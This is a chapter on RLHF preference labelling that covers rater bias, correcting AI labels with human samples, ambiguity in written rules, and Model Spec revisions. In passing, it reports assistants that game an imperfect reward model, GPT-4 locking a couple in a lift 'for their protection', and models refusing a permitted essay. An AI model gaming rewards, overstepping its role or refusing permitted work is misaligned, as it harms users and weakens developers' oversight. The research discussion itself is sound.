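A reviewer reading a few dozen labels would hardly notice a 60 to 40 preference for longer answers, but training can amplify it until nearly all the assistant's answers are long, which users would notice. This amplification also partly makes up for random errors. They weaken a correct preference without reversing it, so training can still push the assistant strongly in the right direction.

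*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews earlier research on this kind of amplification. It cites Gao and others, who found that training an assistant too hard against an imperfect reward model can lower its true quality, and Rafailov and others, who found related effects in methods such as DPO.

Li, Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern. With ordinary AI feedback, the reward kept rising on every type of task while the test scores fell. By the end of training, only 54.6% of the assistant's answers were satisfactory, and even its win ratio had dropped from 58.1% to 54.4%. Labels made with known answers delayed this decline but did not prevent it. In 2022, Anthropic's overtrained assistants added stock comforting phrases to their answers, probably for a similar reason.

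A developer can limit the damage by stopping training earlier or raising β. Either choice also limits how much of the revised objective the assistant learns, because the reward model's score combines its useful preferences with its biased ones.

### Mistakes that people share

Human labels are the usual standard for judging a model's labels, but people also make systematic errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how consistently each person rated similar prompts. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. If inconsistency had been purely random error, the two halves should have had similar averages. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

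One rater gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a very similar request in different technical language. In another dataset, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Age, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen out such raters in advance.

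Consistent raters can still be wrong. Someone who rated every prompt 90 for harmfulness would be perfectly consistent and very strict. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Their raters also judged how harmful prompts were, which is harder to determine than which of two answers is better, and the researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

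Bias is easier to measure when the right answer is known. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. People tend to miss a larger share of cancerous cells when such cells are rare. In one laboratory experiment, where 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and the majority vote of seven people missed even more. This is consistent with the majority formula. If each person is right about a cancerous cell 48.9% of the time, a majority of seven is right about 47.6% of the time, and adding people lowers that figure further.

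The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. Of the unlabelled cells, 20% were cancerous. The platform mixed in gold images, for which it already knew the answer, and told people whether they had classified these correctly. For some groups, 20% of the gold images showed cancerous cells, and for others 50%. Some people answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

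When 20% of the gold images were cancerous and people gave yes-or-no answers, the combined labels of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. An image classifier trained on those labels missed 24%, so it had learned most of their bias. Balancing the gold images reduced the misses but increased false alarms.

The lowest miss rate came from correcting the probabilities with the gold images. If people estimate a probability *p*, the corrected probability *f* satisfies

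$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

The researchers chose *a* and *b* to fit the known answers, first for each person and then for the averaged labels. If *a* and *b* are both 1, an estimate of 35% becomes 59%, and the label changes from healthy to cancerous. When 20% of the gold images were cancerous, the full correction cut misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. When the researchers corrected only each person's estimates, the averaged labels still missed about 55%.

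This was a visual task, so the figures don't carry over to preference labels. But people who check an assistant's answers for rare violations may well also tend to overlook them. A developer could guard against this by adding more known violations to the gold items and comparing people's judgments with the known answers.

Working conditions might produce another shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that people under stress or exposed to distressing material might prefer different answers. They propose a way to test this but report no experimental results. Suppose rested people choose a comforting answer over an equally good plain one 50% of the time, and distressed people choose it 70% of the time. If distressed people make 40% of the labels, the comforting answer wins 58% of the time, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't change that.

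### Correcting 62% to 56%

Despite these flaws, a small number of careful human labels can correct a much larger number from a model. Care matters because errors in the human labels distort estimates of the model's accuracy. Suppose a labelling model is right on 85% of pairs and a single labeller on 70%, with independent mistakes. They would agree on only 64% of pairs, so a developer who treated the labeller as correct would badly underestimate the model's accuracy. If careful labels were right 95% of the time, agreement would be 81.5%, much closer to the true figure.

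Now suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer its revised assistant to the old one. A model compares 10,000 pairs of answers and prefers the revised assistant in 62%. On a separate random sample of 500 pairs, the model prefers it in 60% and people in 54%. The corrected estimate is the model's average plus the mean difference between the human and model judgements:

$$0.62 + (0.54 - 0.60) = 0.56$$

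The model is too favourable by six points on the shared sample, so the developer subtracts six points from the model's result on the large sample. Pooling all 10,500 judgements instead would give 61.6%, because the model's judgements outnumber the people's by 20 to one.

The developer could also ignore the model's labels and report the 54% from the human judgements alone. With 500 judgements, that figure has a typical error of about 2.2 percentage points. The corrected estimate is more precise only if people and the model usually agree on individual pairs.

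| Pairs on which people and the model disagree | Typical error of the corrected estimate | Human judgements needed for the same precision without a model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points | about 1,150 |
| 20% | 2.0 points | about 600 |
| 30% | 2.5 points | about 400 |

With 10% disagreement, the model's labels more than double the value of the human sample. With 30%, the developer would do better without them.

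This calculation corrects an average but doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to training. In one of their methods, they calculate the DPO loss using the model's labels for all pairs. For the pairs that people have also judged, they calculate the loss once with the model's label and once with the human label, then subtract the average difference from the total. Pairs on which people and the model agree don't affect this correction. They show that the error from the human sample depends on the disagreement rate divided by the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement rate roughly halves the number of human labels needed for the same error.

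The researchers tested the method by training a small model to write positive film reviews, using preference labels from GPT-4o mini in place of human ones. They reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor labelling model, and made the correct labels available for a fifth of the pairs. After ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, the model's reviews won 83.9% of comparisons with the starting model's reviews. The corrected method reached 93.3%, close to the 96.1% from training on correct labels throughout.

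The method recovered most of the lost performance from a small share of correct labels. But the experiment simulated bias by reversing labels at random, which weakens a preference without changing its direction. It didn't test a labelling model that consistently favours longer answers or those in its own style. The mathematics applies to such a bias, but a developer would want to see the method work on one.

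The correction also moves the result towards human judgements, including mistaken ones. If the people who judge the shared sample favour long answers, or all misread an ambiguous rule in the same way, the corrected figure will reflect that bias or misreading.

### Which pairs to send to people

A developer can also use people to fix individual labels. Suppose a model is right on 8,500 of 10,000 pairs, and changes its choice on 2,000 of them when the answers swap places. That rate of 20% is close to the 18% Lee and colleagues found for the largest PaLM 2. If the model's averaged label is right on 60% of these doubtful pairs, they contain 800 of its 1,500 mistakes. Having people who are right 90% of the time relabel the doubtful pairs would reduce those 800 mistakes to 200 and raise overall accuracy from 85% to 91%.

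Having people judge only the 2,000 pairs that the model labelled with low confidence would cost $20,000 at $10 a pair, compared with $100,000 for all 10,000. But 700 mistakes would remain among the high-confidence labels. If those mistakes share a cause, such as a bias toward long answers, the reward model will still learn that bias. A developer should therefore also have people check some of the high-confidence labels, especially where one answer is much longer or comes from a related model.

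A developer who sends people the pairs that look difficult needs a separate random sample to correct an average. The model makes more mistakes on the difficult-looking pairs, so treating them as a random sample would exaggerate its overall error. Alternatively, the developer can weight each pair to account for how likely it was to be selected.

JABER uses a more elaborate method to decide what to do with each label. It can accept the label, ask another judge to check it, obtain a fresh label, send the pair for a final decision, or leave it unresolved. After each new judgement, it updates the joint probabilities of whether the label is right and whether a shared bias is affecting the judges. Two approvals from similar models may therefore raise the probability of shared bias as well as the probability that the label is right. The method also plans several steps ahead, so it can send the pair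 for a final decision immediately when further checks are unlikely to help.

Yang and colleagues simulated cases where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable. JABER reduced the combined cost of checking and mistakes by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that tracked the two facts separately. Looking several steps ahead saved 10.05% compared with looking only one step ahead. In a test with real models on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, JABER made no labelling errors and cost 2.67% less than one alternative and 16.99% less than the other.

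These are modest savings over methods that were already fairly sophisticated. JABER's decisions are also provably the best only if the developer knows how often each kind of judge is right with and without the bias. For a newly revised objective, the developer would have to estimate those rates from new human judgements. Checking doubtful pairs and a random sample is simpler and may be good enough for many teams.

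### Measuring the correction again

The six-point correction applies to one assistant, one set of labelling instructions and one objective. A revision can change all three.

Suppose half the answers in the shared sample were long. The model's labels overstated the revised assistant's win rate by ten points on pairs with long answers and by two on the rest, for an average of six. After another revision, the assistant writes long answers 90% of the time, so the average error is now 9.2 points. If the model's labels again give a win rate of 62%, subtracting the old six-point average gives 56%, but the right figure is about 53%.

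Xia and colleagues allow for this kind of change by giving more weight to pairs that the new assistant would be more likely than the old one to write. In the example, each pair with a long answer would get a weight of 1.8 and each of the others 0.2, which produces the correct 9.2 points without any new human judgements. They calculate these weights from the probabilities that the old and new models give to each answer. The method can't help if the old sample contains no answers of the new kind, which could easily happen when an assistant has just learned to explain its refusals.

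The developer has to ask people to judge the sample again under the new rules and rerun the labelling model on it with its new instructions, because reweighting cannot update human judgements made under the old objective.

At $10 a pair, a sample of 500 costs $5,000, or $120,000 a year for 24 revisions, so this check too is best kept for versions close to release. Some revisions affect only a few pairs. If a new rule concerns medical questions and the assistant's other answers have hardly changed, people can judge a new sample of medical answers and the developer can keep the old correction for everything else. The developer must then weight the two by how often users ask each kind of question.

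## Errors in the written objective that faster labelling does not remove

A labelling model can follow its instructions perfectly and still produce bad labels. The instructions may leave out a case, contradict each other, or use a word that readers understand differently. They may also be clear but specify something the developer shouldn't want. These faults exist before labelling starts, and automated labelling spreads them through a dataset faster.

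### One rule and two readings

Suppose a rule tells the assistant to give general medical information but not personal medical advice. In the earlier painkiller example, answer A explains when the two drugs are safe together, and answer B only sends the user to a pharmacist.

One reader takes "personal advice" to mean a recommendation based on the user's own age, illnesses or other medicines. Answer A would be the same for anyone, so it follows the rule and is more useful than B. Another reader thinks the phrase covers any answer a person will use to decide what to take, and under that reading A breaks the rule.

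| | Advice is a recommendation tailored to the user | Advice is any answer the user will act on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Answer B | Keeps the rule, but helps less | Keeps the rule |
| Label | A | B |
| A's best-fitting score lead, if the labeller is 95% confident | 2.94 | −2.94 |

Each reader would repeat their choice on a thousand similar pairs. Swapping the order of the answers or asking again would reveal nothing, because neither reader is making random errors. A developer with one labelling model would get a consistent dataset that might reflect the wrong reading of the objective. If half the labels came from each reader, the conflicting labels would cancel out.

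The developer can fix the rule by adding one sentence that defines "personal advice". It first has to discover that the definition is missing, perhaps by having the rule's author label a few such pairs.

### Gaps, conflicts and clear mistakes

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) sorts pairs of answers by how a list of principles applies to them. In a consensus, every principle favours the same answer. In a conflict, at least two principles favour different answers, and in a case of indifference, the principles give no meaningful guidance. Labellers have to use discretion in cases of conflict or indifference. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), summarising that study's results, notes that such cases make up a larger portion of training data than one might expect. Labellers also disagreed on some of the consensus pairs.

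When a written objective omits a case, it often gives no reason to prefer one response over another. For example, rules written for a chatbot may not cover whether an assistant with access to someone's files should ask before deleting one. Rules can also conflict, as when they favour both personal freedom and physical safety and an adult asks for help planning a dangerous solo climb.

Labellers can all agree because they are following the same mistaken rule. If the instructions had required a US hotline number in every answer about self-harm, careful labellers would all have preferred answers that included it, even for users in other countries, and their agreement would have made the labels look reliable.

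### How much detail a principle needs

Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the labelling model too much discretion over what counts as harm. They prefer rules specific enough for different labellers to reach the same judgement. In their simplified example for requests the assistant should refuse, a response in which the assistant briefly apologises and says it can't help scores 7. The response loses a point for each fault, such as judgemental language, and scores 1 if it contains forbidden content.

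OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) extends this argument to more capable models. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it doesn't determine how to trade off competing values. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would also have no specific boundary to debate. OpenAI adds that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

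Anthropic had tested nearly the opposite approach. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) first wrote specific principles against five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and then nine general principles about what is good for humanity. One of the general principles was to choose the response that a person who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

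In the most controlled comparison, the same labelling model judged the same pairs of answers under the specific principles and under the general ones. The researchers then trained a reward model with 175 billion parameters on each set of labels. On nine tests of related traits, the specific principles worked slightly better overall. The reward model trained with the general principles did worst on insistence on self-identity, where it chose the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The general principles also worked well only at the largest size, with a big improvement between 52 and 175 billion parameters.

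The general principles did notably better on harms that nobody had listed. The researchers trained another reward model on 97,706 comparisons from a broader set of questions. On 500 test comparisons where four crowdworkers had agreed on the right choice, it judged ordinary harmfulness better than a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The researchers then trained one assistant on the general principles and human helpfulness labels, and crowdworkers found it nearly as harmless as an assistant trained with the original Constitutional AI principles. Another, trained without helpfulness labels, became evasive after about 250 training steps. Both also stopped expressing opinions. When asked whether they would say that "we should welcome immigrants", they declined to take a position. A developer might want this neutrality, but it isn't in any of the nine principles.

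The experiment is weaker evidence for general principles than it first appears. Three of the nine principles refer to the AI's own interests or desires, so they come close to naming the traits under test. Many of the tests also measured only models' descriptions of themselves. Kundu and colleagues chose the wording somewhat arbitrarily, and they accept that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the model's interpretation of "good for humanity" comes from its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to detect before release.

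OpenAI's evidence has a different gap, because Mu and colleagues compared their detailed rules with human labels but not with a general principle applied by the same grader. For now, the evidence favours specific rules wherever the developer has decided what it wants, and general principles for cases the developer didn't foresee.

### 410,000 difficult requests

Detailed rules can also conflict or leave gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults by generating requests that set two values against each other. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a request for each pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save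 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. They also generated versions in which the user clearly favours one of the values, bringing the total to more than 410,000.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers scored the answers on it. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using the larger of the figures for the two values. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation if six models score 2 and six score 5.

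They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the majority decided whether to flag it as non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

| Requests | All five answers passed | Graders flagged all five |
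|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When the answers from all five OpenAI models are flagged, Zhang and colleagues see a likely fault in the Spec, because if very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies every rule. In the examples they read, they found conflicts between assuming that users have good intentions and avoiding possible harm. But five models from one company could also share a flaw, and at least one answer passed in about 95% of the requests on which the models disagreed most. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to which rules people should reread, but it doesn't prove that a rule is faulty.

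The graders also disagreed with each other, with each pair agreeing on only 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers, compared with 35.5% for o3. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because omitting established theories made it less factual. Both readings of the rule are defensible, as with "personal advice". A developer that switched graders could therefore change its assistant without editing the rule.

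The test also revealed a gap in the Spec. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the graders passed them all. The researchers used the April 2025 version of the Spec. That September, OpenAI added its safe completions approach, which gives graders a reason to prefer the more helpful refusals.

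### Reading rules as a court would

Lawyers have long dealt with rules that reasonable people read differently, sometimes by telling judges how to read a rule and sometimes by rewriting it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) adapts both remedies for AI. In one example, GPT-4 controls a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. When told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to protect them.

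Five open-weight models judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations.

That rule closely resembles one of the nine general principles in Anthropic's experiment, so the result supports OpenAI's concern about discretion. But Anthropic's labelling model chose the better of two answers to a pointed question about an AI's motives, which is much easier than deciding whether a single answer about, say, a spreadsheet shows a desire for humanity's benefit.

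For the first remedy, He and colleagues gave the models one of twelve strategies for interpreting rules. One tells the model to keep to a rule's wording, another to follow its broader purpose, and the other ten come from more detailed legal conventions. The researchers tested five of the most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the models had no strategy. A strategy that helped with one rule didn't always help with another, so a developer would have to test the strategies rule by rule.

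For the second remedy, one model judged each conversation twelve times, using a different strategy each time. The researchers measured its disagreement with itself by entropy:

$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of the twelve readings that give verdict *y*. If the verdict is yes or no, *D* is 0 when all twelve agree, about 0.41 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for those that lowered the average.

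| Original rule, shortened | Revised rule, shortened | Average disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

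The change to the rule on torture shows how a rewrite can increase agreement by weakening the requirement. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader could say it breaks the original rule, but it plainly satisfies the new one. An assistant that says nothing when a user praises torture might also satisfy the new rule. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. Even so, He and colleagues warn that more consistent judgements don't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intention. They also measured the improvement with one judge model, so different models might still disagree about the new wording.

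### Questions from labellers

A human labeller who isn't sure what "personal advice" means can ask, as Meta's vendor did about ambiguous cases for SAM 3, but a labelling model that must output A or B applies its own interpretation without asking.

Disagreement between labellers can also be a sign that a rule needs rewriting. Dropping the pairs they disagree on, as NVIDIA did, makes the training data cleaner, but a developer who never reads those pairs may miss the problem with the rule.

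However, people don't always ask. Some follow their own habits, as the labellers who favoured the US hotline did, and a labeller working to a quota has little reason to stop and write to the developer.

A developer can build a similar warning into AI feedback by letting the labelling model answer "unclear", comparing several models, or having one model apply a rule both narrowly and broadly. At less than a cent per judgement, three models could each judge 25,000 pairs under two readings for under $1,500. People would then read the pairs on which the models disagreed. This would cover far more cases than a few labellers' questions, and is probably the better way to find ambiguous wording.

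### When every model agrees

Comparing models can't expose an error they all share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, so their answers showed little disagreement. The graders still flagged the refusals, because the Spec said no topic was off limits and required the assistant to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The Spec also included an example in which the assistant helps plan a tobacco company without raising moral concerns.

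Checking the answers against the Spec revealed a problem that comparing them with each other had missed, but it couldn't show whether the refusal or the rule was wrong. Someone who thinks an assistant should refuse to write the essay would want to change the Spec, and the people responsible for the objective have to decide whether to change it.

Judge models can also lean towards the same kind of interpretation. All five models that He and colleagues tested favoured broad interpretations on average, and broad interpretations completely dominated for the rule on minimising existential risks. If a developer had meant that rule narrowly, the models would have agreed on the wrong labels. Judge models also share some of the biases that affect labelling models generally.

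Requests on which models mostly agree but every answer is flagged could make up a large share of all such failures, even if they are rare. When Zhang and colleagues grouped requests by how much OpenAI's models disagreed, the graders flagged all five answers for 9.7% of high-disagreement requests and 0.7% of low-disagreement ones. At those rates, a developer with 1,000 high-disagreement requests and 9,000 low-disagreement ones would have 97 failures in the first group and 63 in the second. Reviewing only the high-disagreement requests would miss about 40% of the failures.

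A clear but mistaken rule can pass all these checks, because the models agree with each other and their answers comply with the text. Someone has to notice that following the rule has bad results. For example, if a rule requires answers to include a US hotline number, a user in another country could tell the developer that the number is no help. A grader that checks only whether the answer includes the number could not detect this problem.

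### Five updates to the Model Spec

The history of OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, shows which faults a large developer finds in its own rules. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would publish new versions regularly but would not write a blog post for each one. Its *Model Release Notes* describe four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such announcements, lists a fifth from October 2026. OpenAI doesn't sort its changes by type of fault, so the last column is an interpretation.

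| Update | Main changes | Likely fault in the earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Principles for agents that take actions; a top level of authority above system instructions; safe completions | Omitted cases, unresolved conflicts, a mistaken rule |
| October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance; when to treat a tool's output as an instruction | Omitted cases, ambiguity |
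| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Omitted cases |
| August 2026 | Handling of false premises; a section on capabilities and limits; removal of advice for older models | Ambiguity, omitted cases, outdated rules |
| October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; guidance on memory and personalisation; removal of most detailed style guidance | Omitted cases, unnecessary detail |

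The gaps between updates ranged from about six weeks to eight months and averaged three and a half months. That is close to the four revisions a year in the earlier illustrative budget, though each update combined several changes and some were only clarifications. There may have been more updates, since the company doesn't announce every one in a blog post.

Every row includes omitted cases, usually because OpenAI had a new product or was paying closer attention to a group of users. Faster labelling helps the company train a model on new principles for teenagers, but it doesn't help the company notice that teenagers need separate principles. According to OpenAI, most updates come from public feedback, problems staff find during development, changes in policy, and new capabilities. The problems staff find include wording that reasonable readers interpret differently.

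The desired behaviour also changes more often than the Spec's history shows. Between December 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI listed no updates to the Spec but announced five changes to the tone or style of its models. One reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe", and another made answers shorter, with fewer bullet points. Labels for tone can therefore go out of date even when the Spec stays the same.

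The removals in the last two updates are relevant to the dispute over detail. OpenAI had explained that some rules exist because earlier models couldn't work out the right behaviour. For example, it used to tell models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, but newer ones learn to do so through reinforcement learning. A developer can drop that kind of detail as its models improve, but even a better model can't determine whether its developer wants it to write the vaccine essay.
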